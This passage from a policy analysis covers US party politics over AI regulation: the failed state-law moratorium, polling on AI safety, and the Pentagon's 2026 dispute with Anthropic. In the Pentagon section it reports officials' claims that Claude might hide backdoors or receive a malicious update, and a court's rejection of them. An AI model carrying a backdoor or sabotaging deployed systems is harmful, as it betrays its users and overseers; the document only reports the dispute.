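Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on Sunday, May 11, according to Hendrix's *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). Early on Wednesday the committee defeated an attempt to remove the moratorium from the text, then advanced the text by 29 votes to 24, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, as Senator Maria Cantwell's office explained in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025). This included rules on both bias and catastrophic risks.

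Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because an ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and they had 53 seats. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but the Senate's Byrd rule requires everything in them to be directly about the budget. Jay Obernolte, who had led the bipartisan House task force on AI, argued that the moratorium would "safeguard" $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with AI, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). This connection to the budget was weak, since a state law on deepfakes, for example, has no obvious effect on the cost of federal computers.

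The final House text exempted state laws with criminal penalties from the moratorium. IAPP reported that Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to remove the moratorium in the Rules Committee. After the House passed the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and at the time a prominent Trump supporter, said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. The House vote is therefore weak evidence of what Republican members thought of the moratorium.

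In the Senate, Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition for federal money. His first version would have barred states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband program. When the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the Byrd rule, asked him to rewrite it, he tied the condition to a new $500 million fund, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025). A state could then have kept its laws by turning down the new money.

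Supporters mainly argued that companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a lobbying group for start-ups called the cost of following many state laws "a complete barrier to entry." OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar complaint to Cruz at a hearing in May. In 2024 Cruz had warned that regulation would protect big AI companies from small ones, but big and small companies agreed on this question. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the measure on national security grounds.

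The argument's weakness was that Congress had no national rules ready to replace the state ones. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop that he might have accepted preemption alongside a good federal standard, but he called it "completely unreasonable" to remove state rules on the promise of future action.

### The Republicans who objected

Opponents of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws ranged from Bernie Sanders and labor unions to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first senators to attack the proposal, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin joined him. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass legislation to protect children from harmful uses of AI. She realized that the moratorium would undo that legislation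 and that the Texas legislature would not meet again for two years.

More than 260 state legislators and 40 state attorneys general also wrote to oppose the moratorium. The letter from Republican governors (2025) was probably the most awkward for Cruz. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organized it, and 16 other governors signed. They praised the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance," but asked Congress to drop the moratorium because people would be at risk without "basic rules ensuring safety and fairness."

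Lutnick had taken "safety" out of the testing office's name 24 days earlier. Seventeen Republican governors were evidently still comfortable with the word, and even paired it with "fairness," as Biden's officials might have done. But they used it mostly to mean protection from harms that voters could already recognize. Their examples of good state laws dealt with sexually explicit fakes, the use of people's likenesses without consent, copyright, and telling people when they are dealing with a machine. They did not mention bias audits, biological weapons or loss of control.

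Others on the populist right objected to advanced AI itself. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought the main concern on the right was humanity's place in a world God had made. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI also think building such a system may be a mistake, though they would put it in different words.

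### The compromise that failed

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a local reason to resist the moratorium, because her state's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had fought for, restricts AI imitations of a musician's voice. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. A law qualified for an exemption only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

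The deal collapsed over that condition. The legal research group LawAI concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about and would cause a lot of litigation. A law against voice cloning is meant to burden companies that sell voice-cloning software, and such a company could ask a court to rule the burden undue. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text, pointing out that civil rights law, consumer protection and other laws that apply to everyone were exempt anyway. That exemption gives some protection to general laws, but the ELVIS Act was a response to AI in particular.

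Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. On Monday night she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to strike the whole provision. "This provision could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," she said in a statement. The Senate voted after four in the morning. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

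When Cruz withdrew the compromise before the vote, he blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "mandate woke AI." He did not mention the Republican governors. Yet 52 Republican senators, including Cruz, then voted to remove the moratorium.

### How much the 99 votes prove

The result was clear before the vote. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there." Senators who had supported the moratorium on Sunday therefore had nothing to gain by still backing it on Tuesday.

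The number of Republican votes needed to strike the provision is more informative. On June 27, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the 47 Democrats were ready to strike it. If all of them did, they needed four Republicans for a majority, and Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Blackburn were enough. The number of Republican senators who really objected was therefore between four and 52. Cruz thought the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and said Trump had told him it was "a terrific agreement."

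Republicans who objected to the moratorium thought their states already had valuable laws, or feared for popular internet grants, according to Axios (2025). Greene called it a violation of states' rights. A senator could hold any of these views and still oppose every federal AI safety bill. The vote showed that Republicans would protect some AI rules, especially those for children and musicians and those their own states had made, but it did not test their views on federal checks on frontier models.

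### Preemption without Congress

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. On November 26, 2025, a group of lawmakers wrote to congressional leaders to oppose putting a moratorium into the annual defense bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They also opposed a planned executive order on the subject.

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14365, on December 11. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money, much as Cruz had first proposed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs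 of Trump executive order* (2025).

In 2024 Republicans and their allies had criticized Biden for making AI law "by executive decree." Trump was now using an executive order to pursue a policy the Senate had just refused to enact. His defenders could answer that he did not cancel any state law, since a task force can only sue and judges decide. But withholding money does not require a judge's approval, at least until somebody sues.

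Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argued at every stage that the president has no power to eliminate state laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules would override conflicting parts of state laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

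Colorado weakened its 2024 AI law before any court settled the question. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The order seems to have deterred other states much less. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing AI laws.

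In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a bipartisan draft House bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, but a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

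The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive.

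### Sorting members of Congress

Because there were so few recorded votes on AI, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS measured the split using members' public statements and bills, which she published as a database in June 2026. She labeled each member generally positive toward AI, generally critical, or mixed, and emailed every member to check the labels. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and she changed some labels in response.

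Nearly 70% of the Republicans were classed as positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite side. Mathur counts 256 members in total, but her party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Either way, the database covers fewer than half of the 535 members of Congress, and those who talk about AI may have stronger views than those who don't.

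Mathur acknowledged that her method was subjective. After she emailed members' offices, so many Democratic offices objected to the label "critical" that the category shrank by a dozen members, or about nine percentage points. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive. The 60% figure therefore partly reflects how Democrats wanted to be seen.

The bigger limitation is that the labels don't measure views on safety specifically. Mathur could count a senator as positive for wanting faster permits for data centers, or as critical for worrying about surveillance or electricity bills, though none of these is a view on testing a model for biological weapons. A member like Todd Young could be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to test it. The database is therefore good evidence of a party split over AI in general, but only indirect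 evidence of one over safety.

### Voters do not split the same way

In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security group, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty percent of adults said yes, and 9% preferred faster development. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, asked respondents simply to choose between safety and innovation, and 76% chose safety.

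Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports two other surveys, both by Pew Research Center. One asked whether AI's growing role makes people more concerned than excited, and the other asked whether they trust the United States to regulate it. YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether the greater risk was light regulation of AI companies or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead.

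| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | Light regulation is the greater risk | 42% | 48% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety comes before innovation | 80% | 73% |
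| Pew, March 2025 | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% |

The parties are at most nine points apart in the first five rows, and Republicans are more worried than Democrats in one of them. The gaps are much wider in the last two rows, which are about who governs. Democrats who want rules don't trust this administration to write them. By February 2026, more Democrats than Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal.

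Later polls without a full party breakdown suggest the same. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,152 adults that June, found that more people were using AI but trust in it had barely changed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

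It is easy to agree that AI safety matters, but poll answers depend on how the question describes what would be given up. When Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025). But when Politico asked in a September 2026 poll whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, respondents were divided, although 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

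Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids some of this by asking people to choose between whole policy packages. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of hypothetical AI policies. Each policy aimed at either safety or innovation, put either government or companies in charge, and was either national or international. People picked policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, and Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. The preference did not differ between people who placed themselves on the left and those who placed themselves on the right, but that result pools all seven countries and does not measure American party loyalty.

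Some polling also suggests growing polarization. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris reputation survey, reported that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost nothing favorable to say about them and Republicans had become more positive. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone (Fox News, 2026). Voters seem to have divided along party lines over AI companies and foreign cooperation while still agreeing about safety.

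### September 2026

In September 2026, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's warnings about AI spread quickly in Washington. Leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were calling for a slower pace. In Ireland on September 13, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never materialize, according to Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026). He phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and called the fear of AI catastrophe a "hoax." Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

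David Sacks, no longer Trump's AI adviser by title but still influential, told worried companies to slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development. Sacks has a point if a company is asking for rules that would mostly hurt its rivals. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't, which is the usual reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone.

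Several Republicans broke with Trump. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development." Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk." John Thune, the Senate majority leader, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Its requirements were closer to Biden's reporting duty than to anything Trump had signed. Politico reported on September 11 that the bill faced an impasse.

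Democrats agreed that AI safety was urgent but not on what to do about it, so there was no single Democratic position. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee with subpoena power, and Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

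Trump signed his voluntary accord with the AI companies on September 29, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. Polling may have influenced him. In *Trump and AI*, a poll conducted on September 15 and 16, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure. Only 28% thought he put safety first, while 73% did so themselves, so at least 45% of Republicans put safety first without believing that Trump did.

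A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

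### Money in the midterms

AI companies and investors had prepared for these elections for more than a year. In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. Woolf reported that the super PACs would target politicians skeptical of AI. According to Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026), Sacks gave his blessing to a separate operation worth more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favored tougher rules.

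Democrats won the House in November 2026, a bad year for Republicans generally, which makes it very difficult to tell what effect the super PACs' spending had. A Republican they supported may have lost because of Trump's unpopularity, and a Democrat they attacked may have won for the same reason. Donors also like to back candidates who are going to win anyway, so a high success rate would prove little. AI itself was an issue that helped Democrats, so the candidates most exposed to the industry's attacks were often running in favorable conditions. Primaries would be a better test because both candidates belong to the same party.

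Money can also influence politicians without changing any election result, because a member who sees $200 million available to spend against critics of AI may decide to sound less critical. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the industry's spending "obviously affects members of Congress." The anxious messages from Democratic offices fit his view, but they also fit the simpler explanation that many Democrats like some uses of AI and dislike others.

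### Why politicians split and voters did not

Republican members of Congress mostly gave Mathur a traditional explanation, that they dislike regulation. Tom McClintock of California wrote of AI that "the less government is involved in this, the better." This dislike accounts for the direction of the split, since Republican local officials already supported AI regulation less than Democratic ones in 2022. But that gap halved the following year, and a long-standing dislike of regulation can't explain why cooperation in Congress broke down only later.

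The timing suggests that Trump contributed to the party split in Congress. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who arrived in Congress in 2023, told Mathur that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress." Vince Fong, a California Republican, praised Trump's leadership as "critical." Republican members of Congress depend on Trump's goodwill in a way that ordinary Republican voters don't, so his cues should influence members more. Those cues have limits in Congress too, since Blackburn walked away from a deal he reportedly liked, and Thune worked on a safety bill in the same month that Trump was mocking the danger.

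Party cues seem to have influenced voters only weakly. The share of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, as one would expect if they were following their leaders, but large majorities of Republicans still wanted safety rules. One reason may be that Republican politicians sent conflicting messages, which left voters who trusted them all without a clear cue to follow. Allen pointed out to Woolf that Trump was presenting technology executives as the good guys while Blackburn and Greene warned against them.

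Donors probably reinforced the split more than they caused it. The $200 million pledge came after House Republicans had passed the moratorium, which failed in the Senate despite support from OpenAI and most of the big business groups. Sacks and his fellow investors have had more visible success with the president. After they objected, Trump weakened the review of new models planned for his June 2026 order.

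Rivalry with China best connects Republican politicians with their voters. Andy Barr of Kentucky told Mathur that AI was "a China issue," and in the Politico poll Trump's supporters stood out for wanting to keep the lead. But Republicans who accept this argument don't necessarily want weaker rules. The Republican governors accepted the rivalry but did not want to sacrifice people's safety to it, and slightly more Republicans than Democrats told Napolitan that light regulation was the greater danger. Some Democrats also worry about China.

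Social position may explain part of the distance between politicians and the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. But members of Congress in both parties fit that description, so social position can't explain why Republicans moved further from their voters than Democrats did.

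## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons

On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. In the "woke AI" order, Trump had used the word to object to how models answer questions about race and sex, but he now applied it to limits on what the government could do with a model.

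### The two limits

Anthropic was willing to supply AI to the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, recounts a mostly undisputed history in which defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

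By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery.

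In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering his department to put similar language into every AI contract. The order appeared in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism."

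Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Critics had accused Biden of stretching the same act when he asked AI companies for reports. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

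### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, rather than a company like Anthropic, should decide how the military operates, within laws that Congress passes. If a contract bans "mass surveillance," somebody has to decide whether a particular program counts, and an officer who is unsure may hesitate at a critical moment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

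The Pentagon's concern was real, because a contract binds an honest customer whether or not the supplier is watching. Still, "control" is a strong word for a contract term that Anthropic couldn't monitor. The Pentagon could also buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

Anthropic defended its limit on weapons separately from its limit on surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. As Claude's developer, Anthropic was well placed to judge this, though the Pentagon runs its own tests and later models could be reliable enough.

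Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, telling the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans." If an agency had lawfully collected a billion location records, purchases and social media posts, a model could use them to compile a file on everyone who attended a protest. Each step might be legal, in which case a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow it. The executive branch also writes some of the rules that determine what is lawful. Biden's ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights was still in force when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, but Trump rescinded the ban in June.

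If the law is out of date, the obvious remedy is for Congress to change it. Amodei made this case in an interview on February 28, arguing that Congress should set limits because the technology was moving faster than the law (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). Until Congress acts, declining to sell a service is a fairly modest use of private power, at least when the customer has other suppliers.

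### What a "supply chain risk" is

Trump's post gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as payroll.

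The law behind the designation is much narrower. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern that a global electronics industry had left military systems open to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it to spy on or disrupt it. The secretary can keep a risky supplier out of those systems, but the law gives him no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business.

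Before using the law, Hegseth had to consult procurement officials, decide in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and notify Congress. He signed the formal designation on March 3, four days after announcing it. His letters to congressional committees did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered. The same day, he made a second determination under a 2018 law on supply chain security.

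Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

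### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on March 9 because the designations rested on different laws. Judge Lin, a Biden appointee, temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. According to Breaking Defense (2026), she found that the record "strongly suggests" the official reasons were a pretext for retaliation.

In her final ruling on August 27, the judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the 2010 law. By then the claim of a backdoor had failed. Both sides accepted that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a malicious update. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and nobody had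 explained why those tests would miss such an update.

The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin noted that the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared it for sensitive work. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement, and the government punished Anthropic the day after Amodei publicly refused. The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the government's lawyers also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, which implied that accepting the terms would not have prevented the punishment.

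The government also relied on the more flexible rules for its own contractors, which come from the 1996 Supreme Court case about the trash hauler. Lin thought those rules did not apply, because a customer can stop buying but can't organize a boycott, and she concluded that Anthropic would win even if they did. Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump had no legal authority at all for his directive.

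The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court balanced the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job.

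The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The 2010 law requires an "adversary," while the 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person," so the Pentagon had less to prove in Washington. The judges also disagreed about how closely to examine a claim of national security. Katsas's approach makes sense if officials understand AI sabotage better than judges do. But if a refused contract term and some public criticism are enough, almost any supplier could qualify. Anthropic raised this objection on October 13 when it asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats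 it meant.

| Government action | What it barred | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation and barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin struck it down |
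| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them | Upheld, with a request for rehearing |

Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies, and defense contractors can use Claude for their other business but not for Pentagon work. The Pentagon had largely moved away from Anthropic before the appeals court ruled. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked transition. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, which even Lin's rulings had never required it to keep.

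The full court does not appear to have answered the rehearing request by December. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Hours after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. As the head of a competing company, he had a stake in the matter. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to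 Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Whether OpenAI's safety layer can block a request matters for judging the Pentagon's motives. If it can, OpenAI has more practical power over military use than Anthropic ever had, and the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something worse, by its own reasoning, than what it punished Anthropic for. If it can't, the Pentagon got what it had demanded all along and treated the two companies consistently.

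Some employees of Anthropic's competitors were less willing than their companies to accept the Pentagon's terms. More than 100 people at Google asked for limits similar to Anthropic's on the Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Who took Anthropic's side

The outside briefs filed in Washington do not show conservatives uniting in support of the Pentagon, which suggests that limits on military AI had not become a left-wing cause. Anthropic's supporters included the ACLU, the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a group of Catholic theologians, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which later renamed its AI program to match Trump's preferred term. Former secretaries of the armed services and 149 former judges also supported the company. The docket lists only one outside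 brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. In October, 17 former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

These briefs are weak evidence of how ordinary Republicans see the dispute, and many of the signers worried more about executive power or their own contracts than about autonomous weapons. The judges did not divide neatly by party either. All three on the Washington panel were Republican appointees, but Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

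Congress's only formal role was to receive Hegseth's letters, but it should decide the issues in dispute. A recorded vote on whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans would show the parties' views better than briefs do.

### Did the label affect the outcome?

Officials used political language mostly in public. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs." Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, the movement close to Open Philanthropy. Both men also made the argument about control in the same posts, with Trump objecting to a company dictating how the military fights and Hegseth to its seeking "veto power" over operations. Another Pentagon post, quoted in The Free Press Journal, said without mentioning ideology that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the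 terms" of its operational decisions.

The private discussion was almost entirely about operations. Michael and Amodei exchanged courteous emails and drafts for three months. Michael's memo complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press, but the passages Lin quotes contain nothing about progressive politics. If officials had broken with Anthropic because they thought it was left-wing, that reason would probably appear in the internal documents as well as on social media.

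The political hostility began before the ultimatum. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The following January Hegseth denounced "woke AI" while announcing that the military would use xAI's Grok, and Semafor reported that he meant Anthropic. An official who already saw the company as an opponent would have been quicker to treat a contract dispute as a betrayal.

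The disagreement over control explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, because a customer that insists on unrestricted use will eventually drop a supplier that refuses. It doesn't explain why the housing finance agency and the personnel office also had to stop, or why a contractor couldn't use Claude for unrelated work. Those measures did nothing to give commanders control of their software. They look like punishment, and Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Such punishment would be illegal whatever the critic's politics, so her ruling doesn't establish that being "woke" made it worse.

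The government's later conduct suggests officials did not take the label very seriously. In April the White House and Amodei held what the company called "productive and constructive" talks about Mythos. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using the model around the same time. In September Trump signed his AI accord with Anthropic and five other companies, four days after the Pentagon won its appeal. Anthropic's politics mattered less when it had something the government wanted, although Collin Burns had reportedly lost his job at the testing office that spring because of hostility to the company.

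The best test of the two explanations would be how the Pentagon treated a company with conservative credentials, such as xAI, that publicly refused the same two uses. If the Pentagon quietly found another supplier, the political label probably mattered a good deal in Anthropic's case, whereas another government-wide ban would mean the offense was defiance. Officials' messages from the three days between Hegseth's ultimatum and Trump's post would also help, since they might show who proposed the wider ban and why. On the present evidence, the label probably did not cause the break, but it may well have made it easier to turn a canceled contract into a government-wide ban.

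## What the political coding of safety means for anti-authoritarian AI work

Political coding is a bigger problem for people trying to keep AI from serving authoritarian rule than for most others who work on AI. A rule against AI-designed viruses does some good while a party that supports it is in office. But a rule against using AI to target a president's opponents has to bind presidents of both parties, so it does little good if each new president cancels the other party's version.

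### Effects on the work so far

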